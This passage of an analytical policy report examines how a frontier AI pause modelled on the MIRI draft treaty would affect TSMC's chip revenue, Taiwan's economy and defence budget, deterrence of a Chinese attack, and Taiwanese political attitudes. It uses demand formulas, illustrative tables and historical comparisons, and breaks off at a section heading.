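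The draft also requires the owner of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could train a minor model but would struggle to train a banned one. Few hobbyists own this many chips, but nearly all of the buyers that matter to TSMC do.

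Permitted training would create very little demand for chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 16 H100s two years, or 32 H100-years. A thousand such runs in a year would occupy about 32,000 H100s, less than 0.2% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that exist. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, but also restricts research into better ways of training general models. Almost all the computing power that AI developers now use for training and research would therefore become spare.

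Companies could go on running existing models, and data centres could stay in private hands.

### Would TSMC still make AI chips under the draft?

Scher and colleagues would let TSMC keep making AI chips if inspectors could track them. Under Article VI, monitoring starts in the fab and continues through memory production, testing and packaging until the chips are in a declared data centre. Production stops at any plant where this tracking isn't feasible or hasn't started, and resumes when the coalition's technical body accepts the monitoring arrangements. Sales of AI chips between member countries are approved by default.

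Sales of chipmaking equipment need the consensus of the coalition's Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. TSMC makes phone processors and AI chips with the same machines, so the rule would probably cover most of the equipment in its advanced fabs. Either government could stop TSMC from equipping a new fab, even while the company kept selling AI chips from its existing ones.

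Chip sales also depend on whether inspectors can tell inference from training. Under Article VII of the draft, owners must power off hardware when inspectors cannot verify how they use it (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Inference and training are hard to tell apart because modern training includes reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing the answers is the same computation as inference. If owners had to power off many of their chips, they would have little reason to order more.

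In its first months, the agreement would slow even permitted purchases. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every large cluster, and owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

### Training, research and inference

The effect of any limit on training on chip demand depends on how much computing power training uses. Epoch AI estimated in 2025, partly from press reports, that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and training and $2 billion to running models for users. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments and unreleased models, and a small part paid for the final training runs of released models.

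The whole industry probably uses a smaller share for training and research than OpenAI did. Cloud companies rent many of their chips to customers who only run models, and Meta uses AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. OpenAI itself has many more users than it had in 2024. A range of 30% to 60% for training and research together is a reasonable but unverified assumption for 2026.

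The largest training runs alone use much less, perhaps 10%, so an agreement that banned only those runs and left research unrestricted would affect far fewer chips than the MIRI draft.

### A cap on training

The loss to TSMC can be written as

revenue lost = A × d

where A is AI's share of TSMC's revenue and d is the share of AI chip demand that the pause removes. Both the loss and d compare a year under the pause with the same year without it.

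In the first year of a pause, d would be larger than the share of computing power that goes to training, because companies could use the training chips they already own for inference and buy fewer new ones. Suppose AI companies own 100 units of computing power, with 40 used for training and research and 60 for inference. Without a pause, they would triple both in a year, which means buying 200 more units. With training stopped, they would need 180 units for inference and already own 100, so they would buy only 80. The pause would remove 60% of their purchases, even though training and research used only 40% of their computing power.

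More generally, if t is the share of computing power used for the banned activities and computing power would otherwise grow by a factor of g in a year, then in the first year

d = t × g ÷ (g − 1)

with an upper limit of 1, since companies can't buy fewer than no chips. In later years there are no spare chips left to move, and d falls back to t.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) cites a forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years, or slightly more than threefold each year. If g is 3, a narrow cap on the largest runs (t = 10%) would remove 15% of AI chip demand in the first year. Limits as strict as the MIRI draft's would remove 45% if t is 30%, and 90% if t is 60%.

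This calculation ignores chips that wear out. It also assumes that training chips do inference as well as new ones would. Companies that wanted newer, more efficient chips for inference would buy more than the formula predicts.

### A freeze on the stock of AI chips

A stricter agreement could freeze the world's total stock of AI chips and allow owners to replace only those that fail or wear out. TSMC would then lose all the sales that would have added to that stock, whether the chips were for training or inference.

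If chips last five years, owners of the same 100 units replace 20 a year. Without the freeze, they would buy those 20 and another 200 for growth, so the freeze removes 200 of 220 units, or 91% of demand. If computing power would otherwise only double and chips lasted three years, the freeze would remove 75%. The loss could exceed 91% at first, because AI companies bought most of their chips recently and few need replacing yet. A range of 75% to 95% covers most plausible cases.

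Chip demand would also depend on whether the agreement froze computing power or the number of chips. If it froze computing power, an owner could replace four old chips with one new chip four times as powerful, and TSMC would sell only one. If it froze the number of chips, the owner could replace all four and quadruple their computing power. Owners would then have a reason to scrap working chips early, which would help TSMC but defeat much of the purpose of the freeze.

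TSMC would keep some of its business through replacement orders. If the stock of chips tripled to 100 units in the year before the freeze, companies bought about 67 of those units that year. Replacement orders of 20 units a year would be about 30% of that volume.

### A halt to AI chip production

The strictest design stops production of AI chips altogether. Barnett and colleagues call this a Chip Production Moratorium. Its main advantage is that governments would only need to know that no fab was making new AI chips, not how anyone was using existing ones. It would work best if it started soon, before companies have built the computing power that dangerous models need.

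If the moratorium covered only AI chips, d would be 100% and TSMC would lose 20% to 40% of its revenue. But the production lines that make AI chips also make processors for phones and laptops. Barnett and colleagues rate verifying a fab's closure as technically ready, since satellite images and electricity use would reveal a fab that was still running. They think inspections inside a working fab would need significant further effort.

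If governments enforced a pause by closing fabs because they couldn't inspect them, TSMC would lose far more than its AI business. Processes of 7 nm and newer bring in 79% of its wafer revenue, and closing all of those lines would stop production of most new smartphones and many computers. Halting only AI chips would require inspectors in the fabs.

### The three designs compared

The table applies the formula to each design. The low cases use 20% as AI's share of TSMC's revenue, and the high cases use 40%. All figures are illustrative, and the dollar amounts are based on TSMC's expected 2026 revenue of $176 billion.

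| Design | AI chip demand removed in the first year | TSMC's revenue loss, low case | TSMC's revenue loss, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training, inference free to grow | 15–90% | 3% ($5 billion) | 36% ($63 billion) |
| MIRI draft, with production monitored | 45–90% | 9% ($16 billion) | 36% ($63 billion) |
| Freeze on the stock of AI chips, replacements allowed | 75–95% | 15% ($26 billion) | 38% ($67 billion) |
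| Halt to AI chip production | 100% | 20% ($35 billion) | 40% ($70 billion) |

The MIRI draft is a strict version of the first design. If AI accounts for 30% of TSMC's revenue and training and research use 45% of computing power, the draft would remove about two-thirds of AI chip demand in the first year and cost TSMC 20% of its revenue. The loss would be about 14% from the second year on. The effect would be closer to the last row of the table if inspectors could not track production or had to switch off many chips.

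The estimate of TSMC's loss depends as much on AI's uncertain share of its revenue as on which of the stricter designs is chosen. A production halt would cost TSMC less in the low case than the MIRI draft would in the high case. A better figure from TSMC for its AI revenue would narrow the range more than further detail about the treaty.

Even the largest loss in the table would leave TSMC with about $106 billion in sales. Its sales were about $90 billion in 2024 and $122 billion in 2025, when the world already depended heavily on its chips. TSMC would also remain profitable. If its revenue fell by 40% while its production costs stayed the same, its gross margin would drop from 66% to about 44%. New fabs that opened without enough orders would reduce the margin further.

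### How soon would orders fall?

TSMC's sales would probably fall some months after orders did, because an advanced wafer takes around three months or more to make and packaging adds to that. Customers have also committed to future purchases. In November 2025, Nvidia reported about $50 billion of commitments to its suppliers for chips, memory and manufacturing capacity. Whether a treaty would release companies from such contracts would depend on the contracts' terms and on the governments involved.

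A shortage of chips would delay the fall further. In July 2026 Wei described the gap between supply and demand as very big, and said packaging was tight enough to limit his customers' growth. If customers wanted 25% more AI chips than TSMC could make, demand could fall by 20% before TSMC sold fewer chips. A narrow cap on the largest training runs might therefore reduce the shortage without reducing TSMC's sales.

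A treaty could also affect Taiwan's economy before anyone signed it, because buyers would anticipate its terms. If they expected a freeze on the stock of chips, they would have a strong reason to buy as many as possible before it took effect, so TSMC's sales might rise during the negotiations and then collapse. If they expected a cap on training, they might cancel orders early.

TSMC's capacity would adjust more slowly than its orders. TSMC said in July that it was building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years. It expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, according to UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026). It could leave some of these buildings empty and cancel equipment, but it had already spent $40.6 billion of its 2026 budget by the end of September. If a pause began in 2027, a large amount of new capacity would be coming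 online at the same time.

### Could other customers use the freed capacity?

Other customers could use some of the capacity freed by a pause. TSMC already moves work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines and converts 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips. A line that makes AI processors can also make phone or laptop chips that use the same process. Within months, Apple, AMD or Qualcomm could order more of a chip they already sell. A new design would take much longer, as TSMC says its customers now start working with it at least two to three years ahead.

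Finding enough buyers would be harder. In October 2026 Wei was cautious about consumer electronics because expensive components and an uncertain economy were holding back sales. He also reported rising demand for ordinary processors, but much of that demand comes from AI data centres and would weaken in a pause.

However, a pause might help consumer electronics recover. AI servers use large amounts of memory, which has contributed to the shortage and high prices that phone and computer makers face. If AI companies bought less memory, phones and computers would become cheaper to make, and their manufacturers might order more processors from TSMC.

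If other customers replaced a quarter of the lost business, a 20% loss of revenue would become 15%. They seem unlikely to replace much more than that in the first year, because TSMC might have to cut prices to fill its lines, and most phones and laptops do not need the packaging that AI chips use. Over several years, cheaper advanced chips could reach cars, robots and other products that now use older chips.

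### Would investors cut orders further?

A limited cap on training could reduce chip demand by much more than its direct effect if investors cut their funding in response. AI companies have raised money for data centres partly by promising more capable models. If an agreement ruled those out for many years, investors might doubt that today's models could earn enough to pay for the next round of construction.

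In the earlier example, companies had 100 units of computing power and used 60 for inference. If investors' doubts slowed growth so that inference needed only 90 units a year later, companies would buy no new chips. A treaty that allowed unlimited chip production would then cut first-year demand as much as one that banned it. With 40% of computing power freed from training and research, companies would buy no new chips in the first year whenever inference grew by less than 67%.

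Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading company eToro, told the news agency AFP that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the largest buyers slowed their spending, for example because AI labs slowed the development of new models. The Straits Times published his comments in *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) on the day of TSMC's October results.

TSMC raised its 2026 growth forecast from slightly above 40% to 44% a few weeks after OpenAI paused training of its latest models. This is weak evidence that a pause would not reduce chip orders, since OpenAI is only one company and investors had little reason to expect its pause to last for years.

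A binding pause would also let AI companies stop spending billions on research and on models that rivals soon overtake, and earn money from their existing models for longer. Cheaper computing power might attract new users, so companies would need more chips sooner. Investors might then support more data centres for inference if they trusted governments not to restrict it later. The MIRI draft would give them some reason to worry, because the head of its technical body could immediately tighten the training limits for 30 days if delay posed a security risk.

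TSMC's sales fell by about a quarter in 2001, when the end of the dot-com boom caused a sudden loss of confidence, although no government had restricted chips. Sales recovered most of that loss in 2002. Orders could recover in a similar way after a training cap, once inference needed more than the spare chips. They could not recover this way under a freeze or a production halt, and TSMC would have to replace the lost sales with other kinds of chip.

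## Would a pause make Taiwan less safe?

A frontier AI pause would probably change the risk of an attack on Taiwan only slightly, and could raise or lower it. A war during a pause would do the world less damage, which weakens deterrence, but China would also have less reason to cut off American AI. The larger dangers are that Washington might trade away some of its support for Taiwan to get an agreement, and that the agreement might later collapse.

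No published study seems to have examined the question directly. The Stimson Center argues that Taiwan needs its AI partnership with the United States to strengthen the silicon shield, which implies that a pause would weaken it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the AI race could turn the shield into a target, which implies that a pause would make Taiwan safer. Neither work is about a pause, so the arguments on both sides are untested inferences from what is known about chips and deterrence.

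### How a pause could weaken deterrence

After a pause, the United States would lose less if Taiwan's fabs stopped. According to an article in The Straits Times, a serious disruption would halt the American AI investment boom and shake stock markets, where investors have bet heavily on it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in January 2026 that such a disruption was the "single biggest threat to the world economy". A pause might shrink the boom before any disruption occurred. If it did, a president facing a blockade would have a smaller crash to fear, and Beijing might think him less likely to intervene.

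A pause would also leave American companies with spare training chips, which they could use for inference. A blockade in the first year of a pause would then hardly affect their AI services, so the companies would put less pressure on Washington to break the blockade.

China's own economic loss (C in the earlier inequality) would fall less, because China already buys few of Taiwan's AI chips. It would fall mainly because a world with less money invested in AI would suffer a milder slump and so buy more Chinese exports.

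C could even rise. The MIRI draft treaty approves sales of AI chips between member countries by default, so if China joined, the United States would presumably have to lift most of its controls on exporting those chips to China. Chinese companies could then buy processors made by TSMC again, and would lose access to them in a war. The effect would be modest if Beijing still kept to its plan for domestic chips, and Copeland's theory of trade expectations suggests that it would keep to it.

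### The defence budget

Slower growth would leave Taiwan with less money for its armed forces, which affects the military losses China expects (M). In August 2026 the cabinet proposed a 2027 defence budget of NT$1.1225 trillion ($35.3 billion), or 3.01% of GDP (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet approves 2027 budget proposal, defense spending at 3.01% of GDP*, 2026). That is 18% more than in 2026 (The Straits Times, *Taiwan proposes boosting 2027 defence spending 18% to a record high*). President Lai wants to reach 5% of GDP by 2030, but the opposition-controlled legislature had not yet reviewed the 2027 proposal when Fakti.bg published *Taiwans 2027 defense budget exceeds 3% of countrys GDP*.

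If a pause ended TSMC's sales of AI chips, Taiwan would directly lose roughly 3% to 6% of GDP, by the earlier estimate. If defence spending stayed at the same share of GDP, it would fall by about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion a year. Even the larger figure is less than half of the $5.4 billion increase planned for 2027. That figure may also be too high, because the earlier estimate used a GDP of $950 billion, while the budget implies about $1.17 trillion.

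Tax revenue could fall faster than GDP. If TSMC lost 40% of its revenue and its production costs stayed the same, its gross profit would fall by 60% and it would pay less tax. The government has little debt and could borrow to cover the gap, but it would be asking for more weapons during a recession.

Taiwan's armed forces already lose a similar amount to domestic politics. In May 2026 the legislature approved $25 billion of extra defence spending, around two-thirds of what the government wanted. The shortfall is about $1.6 billion a year over the plan's eight years.

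Taiwan's future defence budget depends much more on the share of GDP it is willing to spend than on how fast its economy grows. If the economy grew by 5% a year in dollar terms, defence at 5% of GDP would come to about $68 billion in 2030. With 3% growth, it would still be $64 billion. If the economy grew by 5% a year but defence stayed at 3% of GDP, the budget would be only $41 billion.

A weaker shield might lead Taiwan to spend more on defence. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) suggests that belief in the shield has helped keep defence spending low. David Feith, a former White House official, said in June 2026 that Taiwan's defence investment still did not match its wealth or the risks it faces (Fan, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, 2026). Voters who stopped counting on chips for protection might accept higher spending, though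 some might decide that Taiwan should seek terms with Beijing.

### What Washington might give up

The AI race has given Washington a new reason to pay attention to Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system alone relies on 150 suppliers there. If the race stopped, some of that attention would probably go elsewhere. A Brookings paper (2026) already argues that Taiwan's continued autonomy is not existentially important to the United States and so does not justify the costs and risks of defending it. More Americans might agree if their country's lead in AI no longer depended on the island.

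Beijing would also gain a way to pressure Washington. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would run the agreement together, and each could veto changes. China could threaten to obstruct inspections or withdraw whenever the United States sold arms to Taiwan. President Trump has already held back a $14 billion arms package as a bargaining chip in ordinary diplomacy. A president who believed the agreement was preventing a catastrophe might concede much more.

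An arms agreement between great powers can affect the defence of a third place. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan and two other powers. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the American one partly because the United States agreed not to build new fortifications in the Philippines and Guam. Japan captured both during the Second World War, though the concession may have mattered little, since Congress had shown little interest in paying for the fortifications.

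Governments can also keep arms control separate from other disputes. In May 1972 President Nixon ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Later that month he went to Moscow and signed the first agreements limiting American and Soviet nuclear missiles. The Soviet leaders wanted the agreements enough to sign them despite the mining. But Beijing cares far more about Taiwan than Moscow did about North Vietnam, so it would probably press harder to link a pause to Taiwan.

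### Dependence would outlast the AI boom

A pause would reduce the world's purchases of Taiwanese chips more than its dependence on them. Even if TSMC sold no AI chips, it would keep 60% to 80% of its revenue. Customers would still need its processors for phones, laptops, cars and ordinary servers. Weapons contain Taiwanese chips too, and armed forces can take years to test and approve a replacement part.

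The shield argument also predates the AI boom. Addison made it more than two decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Jacobs describes a 2022 Semiconductor Industry Association report, which forecast that US output would fall by 11% if Taiwan's chips stopped coming. The association represents American chip companies, which were seeking subsidies at the time, and its figure is more than three times the loss that Bloomberg Economics expects from a blockade. But both estimates imply that the United States would be badly hurt even if AI chip sales were at their level of a few years ago.

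The global chip shortage of 2020–22 is the best evidence that an industry can depend on chips far more than its spending on them suggests. Carmakers cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic because they expected sales to collapse. Foundries gave the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics, and when car sales recovered, the carmakers could not get it back. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the shortage would cost the industry 7.7 million vehicles and $210 billion in sales that year. Chips for cars had brought in only about 3% of TSMC's revenue in 2020, or roughly $1.4 billion.

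The shortage also led American, German and Japanese officials to ask Taiwan's government in early 2021 to help their carmakers get chips. Sofokleous10's *Το μυστικό «όπλο» αξίας 10 τρισ. της Ταϊβάν* (2026) reports that Kharis Templeman, a Taiwan specialist at the Hoover Institution, described the pandemic as a wake-up call for companies that relied on Taiwan and a glimpse of what a Chinese attack might do.

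A war would differ from that shortage in more than scale. Most of the scarce chips were made with older processes, where Taiwan has a smaller share of capacity and China has been adding plants quickly. A fire at a Japanese plant and a winter storm in Texas made the shortage worse, so the losses were not all due to Taiwan. The world's obvious need for Taiwanese chips also did not stop Chinese military pressure. In October 2021, with car factories still idle, China sent what was then a record number of aircraft into Taiwan's air defence zone.

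### A weaker motive to cut off American AI

A pause that both the US and China trusted would reduce what China gains by denying chips to its rivals (S). If inspectors could confirm that nobody was training stronger models, Beijing would have less reason to fear a decisive American lead.

Domino Theory's *The feedback loop driving the Taiwan crisis* describes how the AI race and military tension in the Taiwan Strait intensify each other. The United States relies more on Taiwan as American models improve, while China rehearses an invasion and tries to end its own reliance on foreign computing power. A pause could slow that loop, although China would still claim the island.

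An attack would also probably end the pause. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power and could start training again immediately. If Beijing valued the agreement because it held the Americans back, the prospect of losing it would be another reason not to attack.

All of this depends on trust, which was scarce in 2026. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Jingyue Hsiao, 2026) reports that after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, President Trump described the push as a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment. European governments said that halting AI was not an option. These were reactions to one company's proposal, and governments might be more receptive to a negotiated treaty with inspections. But if Beijing signed and then suspected the Americans of cheating,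 it could fear falling behind even more, because a secret project is harder to judge than a public one.

The effect on Taiwan's security also depends on the terms of the pause. A freeze on the stock of AI chips would preserve the Americans' large lead in computing power, and Beijing might see that as locking in its own weakness. A strict limit on training would let Chinese developers catch up with the best permitted models. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their draft, but it could benefit Taiwan by removing a reason for China to attack.

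### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how these effects combine. The political value of taking Taiwan (V) is 100, China's military and political losses without intervention (M) are 70, and its further loss from intervention (L) is 60. The pause lowers C from 15 to 13 and the chance of intervention (q) from 0.50 to 0.47. The table shows the results if Beijing greatly fears an American AI lead and if it worries little about one.

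| Situation | S | C | q | Gains (V + S) | Costs (M + C + qL) | Costs minus gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great fear of an American lead, before the pause | 10 | 15 | 0.50 | 110 | 115 | 5 |
| Great fear of an American lead, after the pause | 2 | 13 | 0.47 | 102 | 111.2 | 9.2 |
| Little fear of an American lead, before the pause | 2 | 15 | 0.50 | 102 | 115 | 13 |
| Little fear of an American lead, after the pause | 0 | 13 | 0.47 | 100 | 111.2 | 11.2 |

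A larger number in the last column means that attacking is less attractive. The pause makes Taiwan safer if Beijing had greatly feared an American lead, and slightly less safe if it had not. In both cases the pause lowers the costs of attacking by 3.8 (2 from C and 1.8 from qL), so it makes Taiwan safer only if it lowers S by more than 3.8.

The benefit in the case of great fear also depends on q. The margin after the pause stays above its old value of 5 only if

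70 + 13 + 60q − 102 > 5

which means that q must stay above 0.40. A pause that came with a large American concession on Taiwan could push q below that level.

The example holds M constant, but a fall in M of 4.2, or 6%, would cancel the whole benefit. One year of lower defence spending would not reduce M that much, because China's expected losses depend on weapons and defences that Taiwan has built up over decades, but many years of lower spending might. Washington could prevent this by approving the delayed arms package, which is worth more than six times the largest annual budget loss estimated above.

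### How large are S and q?

The evidence on this question is thin. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act as governments and companies developing advanced AI. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the leading factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, and the Chinese military invaded to take over TSMC's fabs. The invasions set American and other Western AI companies back significantly. The games show that people who think hard about an AI race can come to see an invasion as sensible. But the players had joined a game about AI and would not suffer the consequences of a war, so they probably invaded more readily than a real government would.

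Beijing's interest in unification predates the AI race, and there is little public Chinese writing about the fabs as a military target. That suggests S is small today, closer to 2 than to 10. If so, a pause now would slightly weaken deterrence.

Such a pause is unlikely, though, because governments that care little about advanced AI would not agree to stop it. Beijing would probably sign only if it saw frontier AI as a grave danger, either because the Americans might win or because nobody could control the result. In both cases it would already have a stronger reason to disrupt American AI, and S would be higher than it is now. The conditions that make a pause possible therefore also make the pause more likely to help Taiwan.

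Past American conduct suggests that AI chips add only a little to q. Washington sent forces to protect Taiwan long before the AI boom, and Trump delayed the arms package at the height of the boom. Japan's possible involvement doesn't depend on AI either. Japan's westernmost islands are just over 100 km from Taiwan, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for using its armed forces.

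If AI chips add little to q, losing the AI business would lower it only slightly. A fall from 0.50 to 0.40 would cut the chance of intervention by a fifth. That seems too large a drop to expect from lower chip demand alone, but not from a bargain in which Washington stopped arming Taiwan or said it would not fight.

### Between the announcement and the start

Months or years could pass between the announcement of a pause and its first inspections. Developers would have a strong reason to finish their largest training runs before the deadline, since whoever had the best model by then might keep the best legal model for decades. Beijing's fear of an American breakthrough could therefore peak during this period. But attacking Taiwan's fabs would do little to stop those training runs, because American companies would be using chips they already owned.

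Beijing would also have a reason to wait if it expected American interest in Taiwan to fade during the pause, since an attack would then look less risky later. Compensating Taiwan could have the opposite effect. If Washington promised a large delivery of missiles to reassure Taipei, Beijing might want to act before they arrived. Delivering them quietly before the announcement would reduce that danger.

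Scher and colleagues propose reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Each government could then check the other's conduct before giving up anything important, but the uncertainty would last longer.

Announcing a pause without binding rules would probably change Taiwan's silicon shield very little. Jay Liu (2026) reports in *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* that chip industry sources expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep rising after Amodei's call for a slowdown.

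### The fabs' value to anyone who breaks the pause

Taiwan's fabs would keep much of their strategic value under a pause, because a country that wanted to break the pause on a large scale would need more chips. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say it is an open question how fast a violator could expand production. They mention a rumour that TSMC's reluctance to risk its own money is a main limit on growth, and ask what the company could do with a $1 trillion government contract.

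The United States could use the fabs in this way more easily than China could, because the fabs would lose their foreign supplies if China captured them. Defense Priorities calls captured fabs a "hollow prize" for Beijing. China might still want them destroyed to guard against an American breakout, so S would not fall to zero.

Inspectors inside the fabs would reduce that fear. Advanced wafers take months to make, so China would have some warning before a secret order turned into usable computing power. It would have less warning if the Americans used chips already in their data centres.

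The fabs would also help to enforce the pause. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, argues that a coalition can hold back countries that refuse to join if it controls advanced chips, fabs and access to cloud computing. The United States would have a new reason to keep China from taking Taiwan, since China could otherwise decide alone who received the chips. China, as a joint leader of the coalition, would have a reason to keep the fabs intact. These interests would offset some of the deterrence lost through lower chip sales.

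### If the pause collapses

If the pause collapsed, Taiwan could be in more danger than if it had never happened. Both governments would expect the other to race, and each would know that it had lost time. If S jumps to 15 while C and q stay at their lower levels of 13 and 0.47, the gains from attacking are 115 and the costs are 111.2. An attack then looks worthwhile, because the gains exceed the costs by 3.8.

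Scher and colleagues concede that a country might break out quickly under their draft, because it leaves existing chips in place. If governments dismantled the chips and the supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The delay would give other countries much more time to respond, but the dismantling would also destroy the business that the silicon shield depends on.

Whether S would jump depends on when the collapse came. In the first year or two, American data centres would be full of recent chips, and an attack on Taiwan could not take those away. After ten years, most of those chips would have worn out. If a freeze had limited replacements, the Americans would need many new chips to race, and much of the supply would come from Taiwan unless plants elsewhere had grown.

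The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s ended in this kind of race. Japan withdrew at the end of 1936, and in 1940 Congress ordered an enormous expansion of the American fleet. Japanese planners calculated that their navy would fall from about 70% of the American navy's strength in 1941 to about 30% by 1944. Japan attacked before the ratio fell that far. The oil embargo and the war in China were at least as important as the treaties' collapse in causing the attack. But China would similarly have a reason to attack Taiwan early if it expected to lose a renewed race.

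Negotiators could lower this risk by requiring long notice before withdrawal and continuing inspections during the notice period. Neither measure would prevent the agreement from collapsing suddenly if one side caught the other cheating.

### Compared with moving production abroad

A pause would reduce the world's reliance on Taiwan's chips faster than new fabs abroad would. Strict limits on training might remove about two-thirds of AI chip demand in their first year, while American plants will still make only a small share of the world's advanced chips in 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Trump expects the United States to have 50% of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in January 2029, but it points to shortages of labour and water as obstacles.

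In the long run, plants abroad would weaken the intervention mechanism more thoroughly than a pause would, because they can replace Taiwan's chips for phones, cars and weapons as well as for AI. If Taiwan stopped exporting after a long pause but before many plants had opened elsewhere, the United States would have enough AI chips for a while but almost no new advanced chips for anything else. If 40% of its supply came from plants at home or in other friendly countries, it could ration all kinds of chips and manage without Taiwan's exports for much longer.

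In the earlier rough example, the chips that American companies need from Taiwan rise from 100 units today to 180 in 2032, despite the new plants. Suppose a pause holds their total demand in 2032 to 150 units instead of 300, and TSMC responds by building less in Arizona, so that only 25% of their chips come from outside Taiwan. They would still need about 113 units from Taiwan, so American dependence would grow more slowly but still exceed today's level.

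Asia Times describes a dispute over whether Taiwan's chips deter an attack or invite one, and moving chip production abroad raises it just as a pause does. The two policies differ most in their effect on Beijing's motives. Plants abroad reduce what China could gain by stopping Taiwan's fabs but let the AI race continue, while a trusted pause makes the race less important.

A pause could also change how hard Washington pushes TSMC to move production to the United States. Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable. AI can make it unstoppable* warns that Taiwan's dominance in chips can create tension with the Trump administration, leading to higher tariffs and costly concessions. With less urgency about AI, American officials might demand less, and more of the industry would stay in Taiwan. But they might also use the time to finish TSMC's American plants before the AI race resumed.

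American officials' beliefs about the new plants may affect deterrence before the plants do. Feith rejected rumours that within 18 months the United States would no longer need Taiwan. If a president believed such rumours, or Beijing thought he did, q could fall years before American companies could do without Taiwan. For the rest of this decade, a strict pause would probably affect deterrence more than the plants would. By the late 2030s the plants could matter more, because a government can lift a pause but TSMC is unlikely to bring a working fab back from Arizona.

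## Would Taiwan support a pause, and is its consent needed?

Taiwan would probably resist a frontier AI pause at first, but it could not prevent one that both the United States and China wanted. Its cooperation would matter most for counting new AI chips, since most of them come from its fabs. That gives Taiwan some leverage, although the MIRI draft treaty would give China a large say over inspections on the island.

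### What Taiwan's government and TSMC have said

Taiwan's government and main parties do not appear to have taken a public position on pausing frontier AI. Government policy favours growth. President Lai wants to make Taiwan an "AI island", and his cabinet aims to generate more than NT$15 trillion of economic output by 2040 through ten AI infrastructure projects. The legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025, which lists principles such as safety, privacy and accountability but does not limit model training.

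TSMC does not seem to have commented on a pause either, and its public statements are about demand. In October 2026 its chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors that he saw no sign of demand cooling and that TSMC checks its customers' data-centre construction and power supply as well as their orders, according to 聯合新聞網's *駁泡沫論 魏哲家：AI需求無降溫跡象*. In November, as new doubts about the AI market spread, the company responded that advanced capacity was still short. NOWnews' *AI市場雜音不斷！台積電信心喊話：先進製程需求依舊強勁* (2026) printed the full statement, which does not mention limits on AI.

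Wei has said more about the danger of building too much. In January, when TSMC planned to invest up to $56 billion that year, he said he was very nervous and that careless overinvestment would be a disaster for the company (聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／AI泡沫？*). The fund manager Gavin Baker later credited TSMC's cautious older managers with preventing an AI bubble by holding back supply. In June, Wei denied that TSMC was doing so on purpose (聯合新聞網's *AI 不會泡沫 因為台積電固執踩剎車？*). These remarks suggest that TSMC would mind a sudden halt much more than slower growth it could plan for.

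Investors gave an early hint of what TSMC's shareholders might think of a pause. On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei called for a slowdown, TSMC's American-listed shares fell by 3.52% and an index of American-listed chip shares fell by nearly 6% (張, 2026, *科技巨擘籲放緩發展AI！ 美股費半重挫近6%、台積電ADR跌3.52％*). Oil above $100 a barrel and rising bond yields also hurt markets that day. Billy Leung of the fund company Global X said a slower pace would not change spending on chips and would give companies longer to earn money from what they had already built (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026, *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact*). But he was discussing voluntary pacing, and a treaty as strict as the MIRI draft would cost TSMC far more.

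### Polls and party positions

No published poll seems to have measured Taiwanese opinion on a pause. Polls on defence offer indirect evidence, because under a pause Taiwan would give up some of its economic importance and rely more on American promises.

The Institute for National Defense and Security Research, a think tank funded by Taiwan's defence ministry, polled about 1,200 people in September 2024. Of these, 74% thought the United States would probably help indirectly in a war, with food, medical supplies and weapons, while 52% thought it would send its own forces. In surveys by Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, the share who agreed that the United States was trustworthy fell from 45% in 2021 to 34% in 2023. These surveys predate President Trump's return to office and the delayed arms package. They suggest that voters would want any American compensation for a pause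 to arrive early.

Taiwan's parties have said more about TSMC's plants abroad. In March 2025, after TSMC added $100 billion to its planned American investment, former president Ma Ying-jeou of the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) accused the government of selling the company to Trump as a "protection fee". When Washington proposed that each side make half of America's chips, Eric Chu, then the KMT's chairman, called the idea plunder and said nobody should hollow out the silicon shield. The smaller Taiwan People's Party objected too. President Lai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) rejected the 50-50 split but defended the Arizona investment.

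All three parties therefore present TSMC as something to protect from foreign demands, and a pause would be another such demand. The KMT wants warmer relations with Beijing and might be more open to an agreement that China helped lead. But it would still struggle to explain why Chinese officials should see TSMC's production records when it had called an American investment proposal plunder.

### Why Taiwan might resist

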